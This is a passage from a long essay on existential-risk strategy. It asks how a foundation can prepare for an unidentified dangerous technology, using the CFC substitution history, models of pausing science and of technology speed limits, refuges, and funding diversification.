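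Manufacturers mostly replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do almost no harm to the ozone layer. But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of the HFC most common in car air conditioners warms the planet about as much as 1,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Montreal Protocol to cut the use of HFCs by at least 80 per cent by the late 2040s.

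The warming was less surprising than the ozone loss had been. Scientists had known since the 1970s that CFCs trap heat. The most common CFC refrigerant traps seven or eight times as much heat per tonne as the HFC that replaced it, so the switch also helped the climate. But people had chosen HFCs to save the ozone layer, and only later treated their warming effect as a reason to replace them too.

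Some manufacturers have since returned to ammonia or switched to isobutane, which burns easily. Modern refrigerators need little gas and seldom leak, so Kettering's objections matter less. Other manufacturers use newer compounds that break down within days or weeks, though some of these leave an acid that lasts a very long time in water. Scientists disagree about how much harm it will do.

Each gas was safe against the dangers that people were checking for when they chose it. It took 44 years for anyone to identify the worst danger of CFCs. The foundation's settlement, too, has been checked only against the dangers that people knew to look for.

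### What made people switch

CFCs and HFCs both keep food cold, and buyers rarely care which gas a refrigerator uses, so each new refrigerator that used an HFC meant one fewer that used a CFC. Solar panels are a less complete substitute for coal plants because they stop working at dusk. Cheaper batteries are reducing this problem, and according to Ember, the world installed enough of them in 2025 to move 14 per cent of that year's new solar generation to other hours of the day. But solar panels can't directly replace the coal in a steel furnace. Coal-fired electricity fell by 0.6 per cent in 2025, while total coal use rose by 0.7 per cent.

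Buyers must also be able to switch fairly easily. Refrigerator makers had to change their lubricants and some of their seals to use HFCs, but they could do so in new models while the old machines wore out. A family can put a few solar panels on its roof without waiting for a power station to close. In Pakistan, solar power grew from 3 to 22 per cent of electricity in four years, and the government cancelled shipments of natural gas it no longer needed. Owners of a new coal plant are less free to switch, because they may need decades of sales to recover what they spent on it.

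Law helped most with refrigerants. Du Pont looked for substitutes for CFCs in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. The Montreal Protocol then gave every manufacturer a reason to want a substitute. With fossil fuels, governments have mostly subsidized the substitute and left the harmful product on sale. In *Fossil fuels*, York told the BBC that governments need "actively to suppress fossil fuels", for example with a carbon tax. Production of CFCs has almost ended, while coal, oil and gas are at record highs. CFCs were easier to phase out, since few companies made them and nearly every business on Earth uses fossil fuels. Still, the comparison suggests that making a substitute cheaper is often not enough to displace the harmful product.

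A substitute can even increase the use of the product it replaces. Sandberg mentions that petroleum made whale oil unnecessary, but York argued in a 2017 paper that petroleum did not save the whales. Petroleum replaced whale oil in lamps, but it also powered faster ships, and manufacturers found other uses for whale oil, such as margarine. Whalers killed far more whales in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth.

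The foundation's settlement meets none of these conditions. It will not compete with the unknown technology for buyers, and no government can help it by banning a technology that nobody has identified. The settlement might hire engineers who would otherwise have worked on the dangerous technology, but the foundation cannot know which engineers those are.

People identified the danger before they promoted the substitute, both with solar power and with the replacements for CFCs. German legislators knew they wanted to burn less coal, and Du Pont knew which gas it had to replace. The same was true in 1930, when CFCs were themselves the substitute for refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire.

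People sometimes displace a danger by accident. British households switched from coal to natural gas in the 1960s and 1970s because it was cheap and convenient, and few were thinking about the climate. Natural gas releases roughly half as much carbon dioxide as coal for the same heat. The foundation needs similar luck, but a substitute that looks harmless can easily introduce a new danger, as CFCs did.

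### Why famous cases can't give an average

The nerve agents, the mouse virus and Khan's centrifuge designs are well known because something alarming happened. Historians have much less reason to write about research on a new paint that never helped anyone make a weapon. A list of famous cases therefore makes harmful coupling look more common than it is.

The error can be very large. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of technologies, and *k* is 1.5 in 20 pairs and zero in the other 980. The true average is 0.03. Suppose also that historians write about half of the 20 pairs in which harm followed and about one in a hundred of the others. Someone who reads all the histories finds about ten pairs of each kind and calculates an average of about 0.75, which is 25 times too high.

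Lists of successes have the same problem. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from cost curves that others had published, and kept only products whose costs had clearly fallen. They warn that their sample is not representative. The selection did little harm to their test of forecasting methods, but a funder who relied on the sample would overestimate the usual benefit of a subsidy. Our World in Data notes that most technologies, including bicycles and coal power stations, do not keep getting cheaper in this way.

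Other gaps make coupling look rarer than it is. Histories, like patents, leave out most secret work. They also can't include any coupling that led to human extinction, because no historian would be left to record it.

A fair sample would start with research funding decisions made before anyone knew what harm would follow. Researchers could list every programme whose funding rose suddenly between, say, 1950 and 1990 for reasons unrelated to other fields, and choose 300 at random. They would pair each programme with a second technology, chosen at random from a list of dangerous ones, and estimate how much sooner that technology advanced than it would have otherwise, perhaps by looking at similar programmes that narrowly missed funding. The people making these estimates shouldn't know which programmes had been funded. Above all, the researchers would have to record every pair in which nothing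 happened, much as Miller counted countries that had nuclear power and never sought a bomb.

Even 300 pairs may not be enough. If strong coupling occurs in one pair in a hundred, the researchers should expect to find about three examples and have a 5 per cent chance of finding none. They could learn more about the foundation's case by choosing mainly programmes that resemble it, such as work on submarines, greenhouses and sealed laboratories. But they could pair these only with dangerous technologies that somebody has already invented.

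## Other ways to prepare for a danger that cannot be named

The foundation has to decide what to do without waiting for a fair sample of past research programmes. It has options besides a settlement and doing nothing. Some of them work without any knowledge of the danger, and one is to try to get that knowledge.

### A year without science

The bluntest alternative is to slow everything down, which delays the dangerous path without anyone having to identify it. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimated the effects by comparing a world where science carries on with one where it stops for a year and then resumes. The pause eventually leaves people's incomes about a quarter of one per cent lower and their lives about ten weeks shorter. It also gives them one more year before what Clancy calls the time of perils, when small groups become able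 to engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature.

His simplest calculation concerns a parent whose child is born just as the perils begin. Without the pause, the child lives through one extra year of danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the danger threatens two lives. The benefits of science arrive so slowly that only the grandchild gets them, and they make that life about 0.13 per cent better through income and 0.26 per cent better through health. The year of science is therefore worth having if the new danger kills fewer than about 0.2 per cent of people a year, half of the combined benefit.

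Clancy's fuller models cover the whole world and assume that a discovery takes 74 years to benefit the average person, while an engineered virus could cross the world in weeks. The break-even death rate is between 0.13 and 0.15 per cent a year. Clancy compared this with a tournament in which biosecurity specialists debated such risks with superforecasters, people with a strong record of short-term predictions. The superforecasters' answers imply an extra death rate of 0.0021 per cent a year, and the specialists' imply 0.0385. Even the specialists' figure, which is like repeating the covid-19 deaths of 2021 every two and a half years, is well below break-even. Clancy concludes that a dollar spent on science does 60 or 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year.

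The possibility of extinction can reverse this result. The specialists' answers imply a yearly chance of extinction of about 1 in 4,400, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 625,000. Clancy measures the value of humanity's long-run future in years of the whole world's present wellbeing. If the specialists are right, faster science is not worth the risk to anyone who values that future at more than about 100 to 500 such years. If the superforecasters are right, the threshold is roughly 20,000 to 90,000 years.

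Clancy trusts the superforecasters more, partly because the people most worried about AI seem to worry more about other dangers too. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave a 0.14 per cent chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least concerned third gave 0.01 per cent. Concern about AI is no reason to expect more natural disasters, so some of this gap is probably due to temperament. Temperament may also partly explain why some people feel sure that an unknown technology will ruin humanity.

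Even if the specialists are right, faster science could be worthwhile. The discoveries that make the viruses possible may already be in published papers, in which case a pause would delay only the benefits. Faster science may also end the perils sooner. About 5 per cent of scientific papers published after May 2020 concerned covid-19, which suggests that researchers move quickly once they see a threat. Clancy gives the specialists a one in four chance of being right, and gives each of these two possibilities even odds. That leaves about a 6 per cent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He doesn't think this settles the question, because the loss in that case could outweigh the gains in all the others.

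The case for science is weaker when the danger is unidentified. Researchers can't respond to a threat that nobody has noticed, and if it kills everyone the first time it strikes, they can't respond afterward either. Ord's figure for unforeseen human-made risks, about 1 in 3,000 a year, is slightly higher than the specialists' figure for engineered viruses. Someone who accepts Ord's figure and thinks a pause would delay all of that risk has a reason to want the pause.

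But a general slowdown delays protection too. In the simple race, halving the speed of both technologies leaves the settlement's chance of coming first at one in three. Any gain must come from the extra time for an unplanned rescue. If that rescue has a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, halving both speeds raises the chance of escape from 60 to 71 per cent. (Doubling the settlement's speed, with *k* at 0.5, lowered the chance of escape to 59 per cent.) If the rescue would be a new technology, though, the slowdown delays it too, and the chance of escape stays at 60 per cent.

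Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that people get richer more slowly in a slow world, and richer people are willing to spend more on safety. In a criticism quoted under the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman objected that an early version of their model treats safety policy as a single decision by all of humanity. Rival countries make their own decisions, and a rich country that fears its neighbour may spend its money on weapons instead of safety.

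### Speed limits for new technologies

A gentler policy would let every technology grow, but slowly enough for people to find out what it does. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning *by doing*, which means using a technology on a larger scale, from learning *by waiting*, which means keeping the scale fixed and letting time pass. Learning by doing is risky because people may be unable to undo what they have built, but waiting postpones the benefits.

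In their model, neither a firm nor a regulator knows whether a technology is good or bad, though the firm may know more than the regulator. The firm is also keener to expand, because it bears less of any harm or keeps more of any gain. The regulator caps the technology's scale at each date and moves the cap as new evidence comes in. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap without tax or penalty.

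The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. If the firm knows nothing more, society gets that outcome. If the firm goes slower, it has probably seen a reason for caution, and a reason strong enough to slow an overeager firm ought to concern everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees a better result in the worst case, whatever the firm learns. The cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

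Suppose, for illustration, that a technology does harm that takes ten years to show. If its use doubles every year, it will be 1,024 times as widespread by then. If a cap holds its growth to 20 per cent a year, it will be about six times as widespread, and much easier to withdraw. Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow for people fixing a harmful technology while they wait, and assume that fixing it gets harder as the technology grows.

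A tax on expansion would be less reliable than a hard limit. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) describe a firm that becomes slightly more confident with each year that passes without a disaster, and so always finds it worthwhile to pay the tax and continue. If the harm is rare and enormous, those years are weak evidence of safety. A hard limit would stop the firm however confident it was. Yet in 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo called the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI training premature, partly because more powerful systems had not since caused significant harm. By their own earlier argument, that is also weak evidence of safety.

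A speed limit requires less knowledge than a ban, because the regulator must know that a technology exists and how to measure its scale, but not whether or how it is harmful. To catch an unidentified danger, governments would have to limit every new technology, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. A limit also helps only if the harm grows with scale. A cap on CFCs would have protected much of the ozone layer during the 44 years before anyone understood the danger, but limiting scale would not have helped with the mousepox virus, where the danger came from the result of a single experiment.

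The foundation could at least supply its new microbes to only a few customers at first, for example five customers for the first five years, and watch how those customers use them. It would lose some sales, but the limit wouldn't delay the settlement.

### Refuges, stored food and early warning

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. A danger has to get through all three to cause extinction. If it has a 10 per cent chance of getting past prevention, then a 20 per cent chance of getting past response, then a 5 per cent chance of getting past resilience, the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000. Halving any one of those three chances would halve the chance of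 extinction.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to look for the chance that is easiest to halve. A chance close to 100 per cent is usually the hardest to halve. For example, nobody can keep the damage local once a huge asteroid has hit the Earth, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and storing food. When a danger is unidentified, prevention is the difficult layer, so the same reasoning favours response and resilience.

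People can prepare for the last stage of a catastrophe without knowing which technology will cause it, because there are only a few ways it can reach the last survivors. The danger may be everywhere at once, like a poison in the atmosphere, or people may carry it with them, like a disease. A person or machine may hunt the survivors down. Or the catastrophe may leave some people alive but ruin their environment or destroy an ability they need in the long run.

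An isolated shelter protects against a disease, and one with its own food also protects against a ruined environment. Neither is much use against a poison that gets in everywhere, but a settlement on another planet has a real advantage there. The foundation has therefore chosen the only protection against that kind of danger, but a very expensive one against most others. By comparison, a year's grain for 10,000 people in a shelter would cost about $750,000 before storage, if wheat costs $300 a tonne.

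Building more shelters may not add much. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite an argument by Nick Beckstead that isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide most of the benefit. There is also no perfect site for a shelter. *No Place to Hide*, a study of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, found none that is resilient to every kind. Australia did best, but it depends on trade, and isolation that keeps out a disease also keeps out imports such as spare parts.

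Most of these preparations have little connection to dangerous work. Grain stores and bunkers use old technology, and buying more of them teaches nobody anything new. The risk from early warning depends more on the method. Hospitals that report unexplained illnesses help no one to make a virus, but a laboratory that collects unknown viruses and tests which ones infect human cells might. Some responses are riskier still. Sandberg mentions proposals for vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals. These would be cheap, but they need engineered viruses, and he suggests developing vaccines that don't rely on viruses. He also discusses organisms with an altered genetic code, which couldn't exchange genes with natural ones. They would be easier to contain, unless the change also gave them an advantage over natural life.

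Work on known dangers may help too. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, argues that a civilization that avoids nuclear war and pandemics will have more resources and better coordination when something unexpected happens. This is plausible, and the foundation would get the ordinary benefits of this work even if nothing unexpected happened.

### Looking for the danger

The foundation could choose its protection better if it could find out what the danger is. When the danger is equally likely to be unrelated to the settlement or strongly coupled to it, doubling the settlement's speed gives the settlement a 38 per cent chance of coming first. A foundation that knew which kind of danger it faced would speed up the settlement only if the danger was unrelated, and the settlement's chance of coming first would average 42 per cent.

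The gain is far larger if identifying the danger allows people to slow it down. If governments could then halve its speed, the average would be 58 per cent, compared with 38. The foundation would do better to spend ten years searching before speeding up any technology if the search had more than about an 8 per cent chance of success, even though there is a 26 per cent chance that one of the two technologies would arrive during those years. This assumes that the foundation would return to its original plan if the search failed.

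Eight per cent may be optimistic for a danger that everyone has missed. Sandberg thinks people foresee risks best when the risks follow from a technology's defining features, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Physicists could tell that a nuclear weapon would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives long before anyone built one. But when the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar in the 1960s, military censors, whose job was to spot research with military uses, saw no reason to keep his work secret. American engineers translated it and used it to design a stealth bomber.

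Searching for the danger can help even if the search doesn't identify it. Doubling the settlement's speed stops helping once coupled dangers have about 70 per cent of the weight, so evidence that raised their share from 50 to 80 per cent would change the decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend regular searches for unknown risks and stress that warnings must reach the people who make decisions.

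However, searching for dangers carries its own risk, because a careful list of ways new technologies could destroy civilization would also interest anyone who wanted to destroy it. The foundation would have to decide before it started who could read the results, and a list that very few people can read is harder to check.

### Spreading the money

Instead of learning more, the foundation could back several kinds of protection. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be a disease or a poison in the air, and each calls for a different refuge. If the foundation spends everything on one refuge, it has a 90 per cent chance of being ready in time but only a 50 per cent chance of being the right one, so people have a 45 per cent chance of having the refuge they need. If the foundation splits the money, each refuge has a 70 per cent chance of being ready, so people have a 70 per cent chance of having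 the one they need, whichever danger comes.

Splitting the budget is better here because the second half of the money adds little to a single refuge's chance of being ready. If each refuge needed the whole budget to have any chance, splitting it would mean that no refuge was ready.

The projects should also share few inputs. Two refuges that rely on the same air recycler can fail on the same day, just as the students' programs failed on the same tests. Two refuges also send the recycler's maker twice as much money as one would, and that firm may sell its improvements to someone on the dangerous path.

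Spreading the money across more projects raises the chance of accidentally helping an unidentified danger. If one project in ten is strongly coupled to the danger, a funder who backs five unrelated projects has a 41 per cent chance of including at least one that is. Each project gets only a fifth of the money, so each accident should be smaller, unless even a small grant could provide something the dangerous path lacked.

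### The space probe, part by part

A funder can also divide a single project and pay only for the parts that no likely danger depends on. lump1 wanted humanity to invest in the whole self-replicating probe. The table gives rough judgements about its parts.

| Part of the probe | Who else could use it | What a cautious funder would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can run a factory alone | Almost everyone | Leave it to others |
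| Factory that copies itself | Manufacturers, miners, armies | Leave it until last, and keep it dependent on imported chips |
| Fusion drive | Power companies, weapons designers | Leave it until late |
| Electronics that last for centuries | Makers of satellites, implants and weapons | Pay for tests, but not for better chips |
| Shield against dust at very high speed | A few spacecraft designers | Fund it now |
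| Way of slowing down at another star | Hardly anyone | Fund it now |

The last two parts, the dust shield and the brake, look safe to fund, but they protect nobody without the rest of the probe. Funding them brings the probe closer only if they would otherwise be finished last. Suppose other people will finish the AI, the factory and the engine in eighty years, and these two specialized parts would take a hundred. Funding them could then bring the probe forward by twenty years, with *k* close to zero. If they would take only sixty years, the same money would gain nothing.

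The second case seems more likely for the probe, since its hardest parts also have the most outside uses. The foundation's settlement does better on this test, because one of its slowest stages is a twenty-year trial run whose results hardly anyone else needs. The foundation can't shorten the trial, but it can pay to start it sooner.

This test relies on a list of likely dangers, which may not include the unidentified one. For instance, a brake that pushes against the thin gas between the stars would need very strong magnets, and those could turn out to matter for a danger nobody has thought of.

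### Why someone might speed up a technology anyway

Most of the alternatives are harder to put into practice than the hedge. A general slowdown works only if nearly every country joins in, and speed limits need governments to enforce them. A single willing funder is enough to speed up a technology, which Sandberg counts in the hedge's favour. If twenty funders independently consider a good project, each with a 10 per cent chance of backing it, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will.

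Speeding up a safe technology is also easier politically than pausing science. Scientists resist funding cuts and welcome new money, so a funder who offers to pay for research makes fewer enemies than one who wants to stop it. People also get the ordinary benefits of the new technology sooner, while a year without science would reduce their income and harm their health whether or not the danger was real.

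Even a short lead could be valuable. Von Neumann thought that any separation of useful subjects from harmful ones would probably disappear within a decade. Clancy replies that several years might matter a great deal if AI is about to transform society, because the protection would only have to last until then. Ord also suggests something close to the hedge. Since nobody knows whether faster progress in general brings humanity's end closer, he proposes either finding out or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

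But having many funders raises the chance of funding for bad projects as much as for good ones. If a project would do more harm than good, and each of twenty funders has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial, there is the same 88 per cent chance that at least one will fund it. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse and suggests that funders share what they know before any of them acts.

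The foundation could do this with little effort by asking the funders who turned down the settlement why they did so. If they preferred other causes, it has lost nothing by asking. If several of them declined because they had worked out who else would want the settlement's repair robot, the foundation has probably made a mistake.
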